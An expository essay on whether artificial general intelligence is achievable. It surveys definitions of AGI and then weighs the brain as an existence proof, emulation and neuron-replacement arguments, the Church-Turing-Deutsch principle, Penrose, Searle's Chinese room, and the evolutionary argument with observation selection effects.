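# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is achievable: the brain as an existence proof, the comparison with aircraft, and the evidence from transformers

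## What general intelligence is, and four senses in which it could be achievable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, including learning new ones. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system comes close. Those who think AGI can be built usually point to three examples. The human brain is a physical object and is generally intelligent. Early aircraft flew without feathers or flapping wings. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, learn many different abilities from one method of training.

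These considerations bear on different questions. "AGI is achievable" can mean that the laws of physics allow it, that someone could afford to build it, that someone could work out how to build it, or that current methods will produce it. Someone can reasonably think that physics allows AGI but that current methods will never produce it. Whether AGI is achievable also depends on what counts as general intelligence, and existing definitions classify some fairly ordinary cases differently.

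### Three definitions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is close to the informal definition above. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) settles which people by choosing a well-educated adult as the standard.

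Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that does not mention humans at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down a large collection of existing definitions to the statement that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the statement into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

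The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far and gives its next action. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1, so they don't need a separate rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. $E$ is the set of all environments that stay within the cap and that a computer could in principle simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The weighted sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

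Legg and Hutter illustrate the role of learning with a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward whenever it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A machine built to do that will do badly if the coins are heavily biased, while an agent that keeps count will notice the bias and change its guess. Both versions of the game are in $E$, along with infinitely many other environments, and the agent does not know in advance which one it faces. Simple environments get more weight because an infinite set cannot have equal weights, and because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of being intelligent.

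The measure is so general that nobody can compute the score. No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) lists the inability to evaluate real agents directly as the measure's major downside. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure the length of programs. The lack of a human benchmark is a bigger problem for judging achievability. Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well a person would score, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run. If AGI meant reaching that score, it would be unachievable, but this would not tell us whether people can build something as capable as themselves.

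Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, returned to measuring AI against humans but replaced the single threshold with a grid, "Levels of AGI". One axis is breadth: "narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance. An "Emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th. The next level requires the 99th percentile, and the last, "Superhuman", requires outperforming everyone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI"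 and thought "Competent AGI" was the nearest match to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. They require only that a system be able to do the tasks, even if law or custom prevents people from using it for them.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid on the grounds that breadth comes in degrees, just as performance does, and they propose five levels of breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that there is no agreed procedure for revising the grid's levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

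### Three awkward cases

A pocket calculator is not generally intelligent under any definition, but the reasons differ. Under the informal definition, it fails because it does only one kind of task out of thousands. Under the formula, it earns reward only in environments that reward arithmetic, and it cannot find out what else might be rewarded. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. On the grid, the calculator should count as superhuman narrow AI, because it beats every human at arithmetic. Morris and colleagues instead put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", which is hard to reconcile with their own principle that a definition should look at what a system can do, not how it does it.

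A person who is completely paralysed except for the ability to blink loses little or nothing under the informal definition and the grid, because both leave out physical tasks. The formula allows any channel of communication, including blinking. But if the person can no longer blink, their score under the formula falls to that of an agent that never does anything, even though they may think as clearly as before. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result because they consider intelligence that never shows itself in action to be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Most people would say that the person is still intelligent and that the test has failed. Physical ability can affect the score even under definitions meant to exclude it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, but a tenth of their score is for speed, which includes writing speed and reaction time.

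The third case, a system that is expert in mathematics but cannot learn a new job, matters most for the arguments about present-day AI. Hendrycks and colleagues found something like it in GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. They divide human cognition into ten components worth ten points each, and they gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, zero for storing new long-term memories, and 57 out of 100 overall. A system could score 90 on this scale while retaining nothing it was taught, but they reserve the term AGI for a score of 100. On the grid, the system from the third case stays in the narrow column, because the general column requires the ability to learn new skills. The formula also lowers its score, as it does Deep Blue's.

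OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues discuss, defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Machines already trained for most existing jobs might meet that definition without being able to learn a new job. They would not meet the informal definition, which includes learning. This report uses "AGI" in the informal sense from here on.

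None of this settles whether such a machine would be conscious, meaning that it would have experiences of its own. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition, partly because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for it. The question here is also about competence, so a machine that could do everything a person can but felt nothing would count as AGI. Some philosophers would deny that such a machine really understood anything.

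### Turing's child machine

The modern debate starts with the British mathematician Alan Turing, who also set consciousness aside. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing separates intellectual from physical capacities, so that a machine is not penalised for failing to look human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. To the objection that a machine might play well and feel nothing, he replied that consciousness is a mystery, but one we need not solve to answer his question.

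Turing thought that engineering would supply enough storage and that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, so the difficulty was writing the program. He suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult mind directly. He compared the infant brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The first attempt would surely be poor, so the experimenter would teach the machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, but expected it to be faster because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it.

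Turing described a machine that could be taught with reward and punishment signals, which would make the behaviour just before them more or less likely. He saw that this alone would be hopelessly slow because each reward conveys so little information, so he wanted the teacher to give instructions in a language as well. The machine would not need legs or eyes. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He also warned that the teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the machine. He taught a child machine a few things himself, but wrote that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

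### Four senses of "achievable"

Turing's division of the problem into storage, speed and program is a rough early version of the distinctions that the debate needs. AGI is *possible in principle* if some program, run on some physically possible computer, would be generally intelligent. It is *affordable* if people could obtain enough computing resources to train and run such a program. It is *findable* if people could arrive at the program by design, search or learning. And it is *reachable by present methods* if transformers trained as they are now, or modest extensions of them, would become generally intelligent.

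These senses differ even for a simpler goal than AGI, such as a machine that can carry on a typed conversation. The crudest design is a table with a stored reply for every course the conversation might take. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that a memory as large as the information capacity of the known universe would hold a table for less than a minute of conversation. Because the growth is exponential, a table for half that time would need only about the square root of that capacity. Physics seems to permit a memory of that size, so the half-minute machine seems possible in principle, but nobody will ever be able to afford it.

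Suppose instead that a much smaller program would be enough. Turing guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage, half of what he estimated for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Hardware of that size is now very cheap, so the machine would be affordable, but it would not be findable if people could not discover what program to put in it. Turing worried about this, and Gonçalves quotes him as saying, "Perhaps we may have enough capacity, but just won't find an appropriate programme."

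People may also be able to find a program that the methods of their day cannot produce. In 1950 programmers wrote out every instruction by hand. Turing wrote about a thousand digits a day, and he estimated that about sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to write a program that could pass his test, if none of their work had to be discarded. Gonçalves argues that transformers now pass the test, and that they do so by learning. If he is right, people were always capable of finding such a program, but by a method nobody had in 1950.

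The four senses are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. Anyone with some training can write a program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible line of play, but no computer that people could build would finish running it. Finding a program therefore does not guarantee having the computing power to run it. People often present evidence for one sense as evidence for another, usually when they move from "the brain does it" to "we will soon do it".

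### Neurons, networks and operations

The learning machines that people went on to build are mostly artificial neural networks, which take their name and rough outline from the brain. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out a brief electrical pulse when enough signals arrive close together. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and most neuroscientists think brains learn largely by changing those strengths.

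In an artificial neural network the counterpart of a neuron is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the total through a simple fixed function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $y$ is the output, which becomes an input elsewhere in the network. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers its behaviour depends on. A large network has billions of parameters or more, too many to choose by hand.

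Training chooses them. Engineers usually start with random values, run the network on examples and compute a single number, the loss $L$, for how wrong its outputs are. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how much $L$ would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

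where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this a great many times. Turing had hoped that an experimenter could beat evolution by tracing a weakness to its cause. The slope does something of the kind for every parameter at once, though it gives only the direction of a small improvement and no explanation of what was wrong.

Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers as a computer stores them, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. An artificial neuron with a thousand inputs does about 2,000 FLOP each time it produces an output, half of them multiplications and half additions. Researchers use FLOP/s to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to do the work of a brain.

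## The brain as proof that general intelligence can exist in a physical system

Before asking how powerful a computer would have to be to do the work of a brain, it is worth asking whether any computer could do it at all. People who think so often point to the brain itself as an existence proof, meaning that they show a kind of thing is possible by pointing to an actual instance of it. The argument can sound like a single step from "we are intelligent" to "a machine could be intelligent". Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

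1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. A physical system, the brain, produces human intelligence.
3. Some computer program could reproduce what the brain does closely enough to keep the intelligence.
4. So some computer program would be generally intelligent.

"The brain" here includes anything else in the body that turns out to matter, such as hormones.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, because the informal definition of AGI takes human abilities as its standard. A great deal of evidence supports Premise 2. Damage to a small area of the brain can take away the ability to understand speech or recognise faces, and alcohol impairs reasoning. The main opponents are dualists who hold that part of the mind is nonphysical and acts on the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but in *The Singularity* (2010) he finds little evidence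 for the strong form that this objection needs, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. He adds that even if nonphysical processes helped produce behaviour, people might still be able to emulate them or create them artificially.

Neither of these premises is about computers, and some critics think the existence proof fails for that reason. They argue that the existence of one thing cannot prove that a different thing is possible. Human intelligence shows that brains can be intelligent, but a computer running software is not a brain. On this view, human intelligence doesn't even prove that an intelligent brain could be grown in a vat, because something that arose in one way may not be able to arise in another.

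The critics are right that the existence of human intelligence supports only the first two premises, so premise 3 needs separate support. But they have not shown that premise 3 is false, and there is no general rule that a simulation can never do what the original does. A brain in a vat is plainly possible, so the vat example raises doubt only about whether one is findable, meaning whether anyone could work out how to grow it.

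### The emulation argument

Chalmers has an argument of his own that starts from the brain, and it aims higher than the existence proof. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
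2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws, both individually and in how they interact. Every other organ of the body appears to work this way. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the term this narrow because, if it covered anything that prevented AI, the conclusion that AI will exist unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

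Chalmers's second premise is much stronger than the existence proof requires, and he supports it in two ways. He claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that a close enough simulation would emulate any machine made of them. This concerns whether emulation is possible in principle. He also observes that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight, which is supposed to show that emulation will be achieved. Someone can accept the claim about physics and doubt the forecast. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for example, claim that people cannot obtain the models an emulation would need. Chalmers admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. His separate argument, that evolution produced intelligence without any foresight, is about whether people could find an intelligent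 system.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Premise 3 of the existence proof is easier to assess if we consider the brain one part at a time. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines tiny robots entering a living brain. Each attaches to a neuron and learns its behavior and connections until it can simulate the neuron well enough to replace it. The robot might leave the neuron's inputs and outputs in place and send the signals by radio to a computer, which calculates the response. The robots then move on to other neurons until they have replaced them all.

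If each neuron's replacement sends exactly the signals the neuron would have sent, the neighbouring neurons behave as before, and so does the person. Someone who could do long division and argue about politics at the start can still do both at the end, when a computer does everything her neurons did. She could lose an ability only if some neuron received the wrong signals, and by assumption none does.

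The thought experiment assumes that a computer could do the work of each part of a brain, so it does not prove that a computer could do the work of the whole. Chalmers acknowledges that if a neuron responds to its inputs in a way that no program can calculate, no program can replace it. The robots would also have to replace anything besides neurons that affects the outcome, including smaller parts inside the neurons. But the thought experiment rules out the possibility that a computer could reproduce every part of the brain, and every interaction between the parts, and still fail to reproduce what the brain does. Anyone who rejects premise 3 therefore has to identify a part or an interaction that no program can reproduce.

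Chalmers is interested in what would happen to the person's consciousness. He thinks it would be strange for it to vanish with one tiny replacement, and almost as strange for it to fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed, so he concludes that it would probably remain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar replacement in 1980, with computer chips. In the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, the person goes on speaking exactly as before but eventually stops meaning anything by it. The two accounts differ greatly on what happens to the person's mind, but in both the behaviour stays the same.

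### The Church-Turing thesis and the physical principle

People who think that a program could reproduce every part of the brain often cite the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the 1930s. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following rules of the form "if you are in state P and read symbol Q, do R". A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, as could a laptop with unlimited memory. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning one that a clerk could do with pencil and paper by following a procedure that requires no insight.

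So the thesis is about procedures a clerk could follow, not about what brains or other physical objects do. Pigliucci (2013) quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland, who says it is a common mistake to think Turing's results entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, or any other physical system. *Computation and the Brain* comes close to that mistake. It observes that brains seem to work by cause and effect, and infers that they appear equivalent to a Turing machine in some formal sense.

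Showing that a system works by cause and effect is not enough to show that a computer can reproduce it, because there are well-defined functions that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example takes any program as its input and gives 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Almost all functions from whole numbers to whole numbers have no program that computes them, because all programs can be put in a single numbered list and all these functions cannot. A physical object that responded to its surroundings according to one of these uncomputable functions would still work by cause and effect.

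The physicist David Deutsch supplied the missing claim in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, which is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment could distinguish the computer from the original system. This requires the possible results to have the same probabilities for every way of preparing the system and every measurement made afterwards. The computer must also work "by finite means", which means that at each step only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change is finitely long.

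Turing's machine does not meet this standard if physics is classical. A pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range. A Turing machine takes only finite strings of symbols as input, so it has to round off nearly every angle. This is one reason Deutsch described a new kind of machine, a universal quantum computer. He argued that, as far as we know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system.

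The brain argument doesn't depend on having such a machine, because premise 3 requires only a close enough reproduction. A quantum computer also cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. A clerk could simulate a quantum computer by multiplying tables of numbers, but the task would soon become hopeless, because the list of numbers describing the computer's state doubles in length with each two-state element added to its memory.

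Deutsch presents his principle as a claim about physics. Mathematics cannot prove it, because mathematics does not determine the laws of nature. We can compute even addition only because those laws happen to allow objects that add. They might also have allowed a device that could determine whether any given program will ever stop. We could test a theory that predicted such a device by running programs on an ordinary computer. If a program stopped after the device had classified it as running forever, the theory would be wrong.

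Nobody has found such a device, although the general rules of quantum theory do not forbid one. Deutsch compares the status of his principle to that of the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute the principle, because there are infinitely many programs and an untried one might always work. But a theory that contradicted the principle and passed its own tests would count against it.

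The existence proof needs a much weaker claim than Deutsch's principle, which covers perfect simulation of every finite physical object, including objects under conditions that physicists barely understand. Premise 3 requires only an approximate simulation of the brain. The discovery of an uncomputable process inside black holes would therefore leave premise 3 intact. Such a process would refute the premise only if it occurred in the brain and contributed to intelligence.

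### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks that there is such a process. His argument rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose a program, S, prints only true statements of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct, from the rules of S, a statement of arithmetic G that is true exactly when S never prints it. If S printed G, then G would be false, but S prints only true statements. So S never prints G, and G is true.

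Penrose applies this to people, as the philosopher J. R. Lucas did in 1961. Suppose that S prints exactly the arithmetical statements that human mathematicians can establish. A mathematician can follow the reasoning in the last paragraph and see that G is true, but S never prints G, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument applies to any other program, so Penrose concludes that human mathematical ability is not the work of a program.

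The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* S never prints a falsehood. We may be confident of that for a short, familiar program, but a program that could do everything mathematicians can do would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it was free of mistakes. Gödel's theorem does imply that if mathematicians are equivalent to an error-free program, they cannot prove that this program is error-free. This limit on self-knowledge would apply equally to the machine and to us. Real mathematicians also make mistakes, and the argument doesn't apply to a program that makes them too.

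Chalmers answers Penrose differently. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system but thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, Chalmers says, engineers could build an artificial system that relies on the same processes. Intelligent machines would still be possible, but this reply gives up premise 3, which is about programs. I therefore think the first reply matters more for the existence proof.

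Penrose also needs a physical process that current theories don't describe and that affects how people think. Ordinary quantum effects in neurons would not be enough, since by Deutsch's account they would not let the brain compute anything a Turing machine can't.

Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, also denied that a computer could emulate human thought, arguing that the brain does not work by applying explicit rules to symbols. That may well be true of the brain, but an artificial neural network doesn't work that way either, and it runs on an ordinary computer.

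### Chaos

A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. It is a simple object, and yet nobody can predict its wilder swings for long. A small error $\delta_0$ in measuring the starting position grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the rate of growth. If the error grows tenfold every second, then measuring the starting position a million times more accurately gives only six more seconds of good prediction. A computer also rounds its numbers, so its simulated pendulum will soon part company with the real one even if the starting measurement was perfect. If a computer can't keep up with two rods and a hinge, the objection goes, it has no hope with a brain.

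Brains may well be chaotic in this sense. A reader commenting on *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* (2012) guesses that many small random fluctuations in the brain grow until they make a noticeable difference, as they do in the weather. If that is right, no computer will ever predict exactly what a particular person will say days in advance.

But an emulation only has to behave as some normal brain might. It doesn't have to predict what a particular brain will do. The simulated double pendulum ends up in the wrong place, but it still swings the way double pendulums swing. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris six months from now, but it can produce realistic rain. If we could make two exact copies of a person and nudge one molecule in one of them, their behaviour would presumably diverge too, and both would still be intelligent. Chalmers requires only approximate patterns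 of behaviour. Even Deutsch's perfect simulation has to match only the probabilities of different outcomes, and if thinking needs some randomness, a computer can use a source of random numbers.

Chaos would threaten premise 3 only if rounding made the simulated brain worse at thinking, rather than just leading it to different thoughts. It is hard to see how a real brain's intelligence could depend on detail as fine as, for example, cascades of activity that disappear when a computer rounds off the voltage in each neuron. People keep thinking while heat constantly jostles the molecules in their brains, brain cells die, and the brain's temperature rises and falls.

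### Does a simulated fire burn?

A simulation of a thing, even a perfect one, usually lacks the effects of the real thing. The philosopher John Searle used this point against AI in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which is still central to the debate. He wrote that nobody supposes a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. *The modern phlogiston*, published in The Conversation, adds the example of a pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator and is still in Melbourne afterwards. The article, by an engineer and neuroscientist, still treats AGI as achievable, but proposes building it from inorganic brain tissue with real electrical pulses and electromagnetic fields.

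Chalmers points out that a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Being wet depends on what a thing is made of, but being a computer depends only on how its parts affect one another, which a simulation can reproduce. The same is true of arithmetic. When a laptop simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, the answer, 42, is as useful as one from a real calculator.

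If intelligence is the ability to do cognitive tasks, it looks much more like arithmetic than heat, because these tasks mostly produce information, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a plan. A valid proof written by a simulated mathematician is still a valid proof, and other mathematicians can check it. Similarly, engineers can test an autopilot program in a flight simulator, then connect it to the instruments and controls of a real aircraft and have it steer. Although the simulator can't produce the lift that a real aircraft needs, the same program can make the steering decisions in both.

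Electromagnetic fields may affect when neurons fire. If so, an emulation would have to calculate the fields as well, which would take more computation. This would undermine premise 3 only if the fields did something that no program could calculate.

### The Chinese room

Searle would not accept that intelligence is like arithmetic, because he thinks a computer doesn't understand arithmetic either. He was arguing against a view he called "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, even though this isn't stated in the story. Supporters of strong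 AI took this as real understanding.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in, identifying the characters purely by shape. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he sends out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

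The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and leave the room, and he would still not understand Chinese. Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined the man running this simulation by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

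The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges this answer by combining Searle's Chinese room with neuron replacement. Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one by one. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside each disabled one, and Searle operates these by radio from his room, following a program. Otto's behaviour never changes, and Searle has no idea what he is controlling. It is hard to say after which operation Otto would stop understanding his own words. If he never does, Searle's ignorance is weak evidence about what the whole system understands.

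Searle's argument is about understanding, not behaviour. He grants from the start that the program gives perfect answers, and his argument depends on this. He says that a machine could "obviously" think, since people are such machines. He thinks an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, possibly with a different chemistry, but he denies that running a program could ever be enough.

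The Chinese room therefore doesn't refute premise 3, at least if "keep the intelligence" means keeping the abilities. It doesn't support premise 3 either, because Searle assumes that someone could write the rules. It does matter for the word "intelligent" in the conclusion, because if being intelligent requires understanding in Searle's sense, a program might do every cognitive task a person can do and still not be intelligent. Chalmers avoids this problem by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, on the grounds that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they truly understood anything. The informal definition of AGI avoids the problem too.

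### Possible at what price?

The case for premise 3 relies on the idea that, if all else failed, a computer could simulate the physics of the brain in minute detail. A rough calculation shows how much computation this could take. A human brain contains about $10^{26}$ atoms, and molecular simulations typically advance in steps of about $10^{-15}$ seconds. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating one second of brain activity would take $10^{41}$ FLOP. A computer that does $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers, would need $10^{23}$ seconds, which is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Someone would also have to determine the starting position of every atom.

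AGI can be possible in principle even if this is the only way to get it, just as the half-minute conversation table is. If a well-supported conjecture about physics is right, the existence proof shows that AGI is possible in this sense. It doesn't show whether a program could leave out nearly all of this detail and still be intelligent, or whether anyone could find such a program.

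## Whether people could find such a system by search or learning

A program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose, very generously, that some generally intelligent program is only a thousand bits long. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of that length. A computer testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{36}$ by now. Blind guessing won't work, so anyone who expects people to find AGI needs a reason to think a better kind of search would. The most common reason given is that evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced general intelligence once.

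### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976, and Chalmers made it again in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote both of them. Chalmers's version is short:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
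3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Almost nobody in this debate disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is appealing because engineers have advantages over natural selection. They can plan ahead and reuse a part from one design in an unrelated one. They can also keep developing a program that is useless until it works, whereas every one of our ancestors had to survive long enough to reproduce.

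Shulman and Bostrom point out that premise 2 could be read in two ways. One is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be extremely difficult, and that clever people usually solve problems that aren't extremely difficult. This reading needs some independent reason to trust the engineers' ability. Someone who trusted it enough wouldn't need to mention evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even the problems that evolution couldn't.

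The other reading is that people could rerun evolution on a computer, using genetic algorithms. These programs make copies of candidate solutions with random changes, test them, and copy the best ones again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation this would take. They credit each of the world's $10^{19}$ insects with the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, then multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any moment. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run. Getting through a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take

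$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

The estimates range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached $10^{16}$. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century of growth at that rate would fall just short of the lowest estimate.

An engineer could skip much of this. Most natural selection has acted on traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as the chemistry of cells and immune defenses against parasites, which a computer doesn't need. Evolution also keeps producing the same lethal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and admit they have no good way to tell. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their environment.

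Researchers train today's neural networks with gradient descent, which calculates how the error changes with each parameter. This gives it a huge advantage over natural selection, which depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves. But gradient descent only adjusts the numbers inside a design that somebody has already chosen, while evolution also produced the brain's design.

### The selection effect

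Both readings of premise 2 assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the fact that it evolved on Earth might be no evidence for this, even though it seems like good evidence.

They compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces intelligence. Either way, anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect: the conditions for making an observation affect what the observer is likely to see. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that everyone they interviewed won, whatever the odds were.

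The effect matters only if the universe is large enough for such a lucky planet to exist somewhere. Cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite, so this condition gives little reason to dismiss the effect.

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is, so you should assign heads a probability of 100/101.

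The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour possibilities with more people in them. Before you learn your room number, SIA makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms cancels this exactly, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about $10^{1000}$ times as many observers like us, so under SIA we should raise the odds of easy evolution by about that factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the biological evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not hard. Many people will see this as a problem with SIA. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any chance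 to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it.

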